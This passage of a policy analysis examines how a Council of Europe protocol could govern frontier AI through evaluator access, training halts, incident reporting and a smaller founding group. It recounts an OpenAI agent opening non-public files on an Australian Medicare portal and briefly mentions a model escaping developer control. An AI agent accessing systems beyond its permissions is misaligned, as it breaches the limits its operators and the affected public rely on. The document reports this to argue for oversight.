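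Companies have started to offer access voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, promised to bring in permanent outside evaluators immediately, according to OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*. A protocol could stop companies from withdrawing such offers when they become inconvenient.

#### Power to halt training or release

The mildest way to halt a model is a waiting period. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days of safety checks after a new model finishes training, according to Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model and has postponed its next training run by six weeks. A stricter rule would require every party to have an authority that can stop a dangerous project, and the strictest would give that power to an international body.

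The First Protocol is the closer comparison, because a power to halt training would also restrict something that some governments consider legitimate, and they would probably ask for opt-outs. Those opt-outs would do more damage in an AI protocol. France can still punish genocide denial at home if Norway declines to, but if one country declined to halt dangerous training, its companies could overtake those that had stopped, and other governments would be under pressure to let theirs resume.

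Neither cybercrime protocol lets an international body give orders to a company. States might accept a duty to establish their own power to halt frontier AI work, since they would decide when to use it, but far fewer would let a foreign institute close a laboratory on their territory.

A halt also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined several weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its restrictions should end altogether. He recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need a chance to respond if an outsider did the same. This is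 slightly longer than the roughly three months' notice the Budapest Convention requires.

#### Incident notification

A duty to report incidents would be the requirement most like the Second Protocol. Both need offices that can exchange information quickly, and the Budapest Convention's round-the-clock contact points would be a good model. But police start an exchange because they know that something has happened and what information they need. After an AI incident, the developer may be the only one who knows, so the exchange has to start with the developer's report.

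The United States and China are setting up such a channel without a treaty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let either government promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

### Would a notification duty have helped Australia?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

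A protocol that applied to both the United States and Australia could have required a company to tell its own government within three days of discovering an incident, and that government to warn any other affected country within one more day. Under those rules, Australia would have heard between 5 August and 4 September, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. That is six to 36 days earlier than it did.

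Officials could have used that time to find out how the agent got in, fix the weakness and check whether the files contained anyone's personal details. The time matters most if the weakness was still open, because someone else might have found it in the meantime.

OpenAI took at least a month to discover the incident, and the duty would not have made it notice sooner. A deadline that starts at discovery could give a careless company a reason not to look closely. The protocol would therefore also need to make developers keep and regularly review records of what their agents do. Article 16 of the AI Convention already calls for monitoring but leaves the details to each party.

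The protocol would also have to define an incident. If the reporting duty covered only deaths, injuries and major damage, an AI agent's unauthorised access to some files might not count. If it covered every unauthorised access, contact points could receive more reports than they could usefully read. The Second Protocol's drafters tried to avoid this problem by defining emergencies narrowly.

In reality, neither country had any such duty. The result would depend on which of them had joined.

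| Parties to the protocol | Who would have had to tell Australia? |
|---|---|
| Neither country | Nobody, under the protocol |
| Australia only | OpenAI, if Australia's own law applied to it. The American government would have no duty |
| United States only | The American government, if the protocol also required warnings to countries outside it |
| Both | The American government, after OpenAI had reported to it |

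Both countries would also have had to join the AI Convention, which Australia has not signed. When the convention opened for signature, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that signing could prompt Australia to speed up its planned AI rules.

Australia would not need to join a treaty to require incident reports from companies that operate there. A protocol would give it the American government's help with a company that reports late, and warnings about agents whose developers do no business in Australia.

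The Budapest Convention would not have filled the gap, although both countries belong to it. Australia could have asked the United States to preserve OpenAI's records, but only once it knew about the incident. The convention's offence of illegal access also requires intent. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to open the files, there may have been no crime to investigate.

### What do the United States and China say about binding rules?

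*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats the United States and China as the two places where developers build frontier models. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on the trend Finke uses.

US negotiators and the European Commission dominated the discussions on the AI Convention, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). President Trump now rejects international regulation. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's usual word for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also thinks the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", which leaves room for domestic oversight.

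Some members of Congress want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. But Congress can't ratify a treaty without the president, so American membership looks very unlikely while Trump is in office.

China's position is less clear. OhmyNews reports that in September 2026 the Chinese government dismissed calls to slow down. The foreign ministry spokesman it quotes said that fearmongering, confrontation and destructive competition got in the way of sound global governance, but he did not rule out binding rules. In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

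China seems to prefer other institutions for this work and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, argues for a UN-centred system. The report is not government policy, but it is consistent with China's initiatives.

A Council of Europe protocol would offer China much less influence, because European governments would adopt the text and any party to the AI Convention could veto China's invitation. Villalobos and Maas worried about this kind of division, in which the United States and its allies might agree on fairly light safety rules while China gathered excluded countries around a rival treaty with stricter rules and more sharing of benefits.

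For now, the United States and China prefer to deal with each other directly. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expects the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also says Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

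These talks cover some of what a protocol would, particularly incidents and testing. They may build trust for a later treaty, but they may also make one seem unnecessary. Neither government has taken on a binding duty, and Australia would learn nothing through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

### Could a smaller group start first?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first, although they want it to apply worldwide eventually. Under the Council of Europe's standard clauses, the EU, Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Japan would be enough to bring such a protocol into force, but the last four would first have to ratify the AI Convention, as the EU has done.

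None of them is home to a leading developer the way the United States and China are, though Britain would have some influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Critics could fairly say that the protocol would leave most frontier development untouched, since a company training a model in Texas would have no obligations to these governments during training.

But it would probably want to sell the model in Europe and Japan, which could block sales until the model had passed the required tests. Villalobos and Maas suggest making market access depend on compliance, partly because this can influence companies and states outside a treaty. The group could get access for evaluators the same way. It could also require companies that sell in member states to report incidents affecting those states, though it would have no help from the American government if a company failed to report.

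The same pressure works poorly against a training run, and it would not reach a model that a company used only internally. It also has limits for released models, because a company might keep its best model out of Europe rather than let inspectors examine it, and European businesses would soon complain that their competitors elsewhere had a better one. A model that escaped its developer's control in California could also harm people in Norway, whether or not the company sold it there.

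Chips might offer more leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* names the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the partners for its joint project, and all four have important roles in making chips or the machines that produce them. But the United States would lead that project, and would lead the export-control plan of Scher and colleagues jointly with China. These four countries seem unlikely to stop supplying American companies to make the United States sign a treaty, especially as most of them rely on it for their defence.

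Starting with a few countries therefore makes sense for some duties but little sense for others. The Second Protocol's tools are nearly useless until the right countries join. A rule on testing would protect customers in the member countries from the first day, even with only five parties, and the United States could join later under a different president. A limit on training would achieve almost nothing without the United States and China, and it would put the members' own developers at a disadvantage.

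A small protocol could also turn out to be mainly a signal. Mujib Jimoh sees the AI Convention that way so far, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). If five governments with no frontier developers promised to control training that happens elsewhere, they could easily produce another such treaty. They would be more credible if they began with the models sold in their own countries.

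### Would a protocol arrive in time?

The First Protocol took more than four years from the start of drafting to entry into force, and the Second is still not in force more than nine years after the T-CY approved its mandate. AI changes a great deal in four years, which is almost seven times the seven-month gap that Finke uses between the best American models and the Chinese models that match them. If that gap holds, a Chinese developer will match today's best American model by about July 2027, when governments would barely have agreed on a mandate for a protocol.

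The gap measures how far China is behind, so it is only an indirect guide to the speed of progress. Still, it suggests that a protocol drafted around the leading companies of 2026 could miss some important developers by the time it took effect. A rule covering any company above the threshold would stay relevant for longer.

Governments can work faster than they did on the Second Protocol. They concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent treaty and drafted the First Protocol in under two years. Ratification is harder to speed up, since each parliament has its own timetable.

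The drafters could allow for this by putting figures and lists of tests in annexes instead of the main text. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a single framework instrument with annexes that governments negotiate. A safety protocol could put its compute threshold in an annex and let the parties change it by vote, without another round of ratifications. States would have to accept that a majority could tighten the rules for their companies, which may be hard for any country with a frontier developer.
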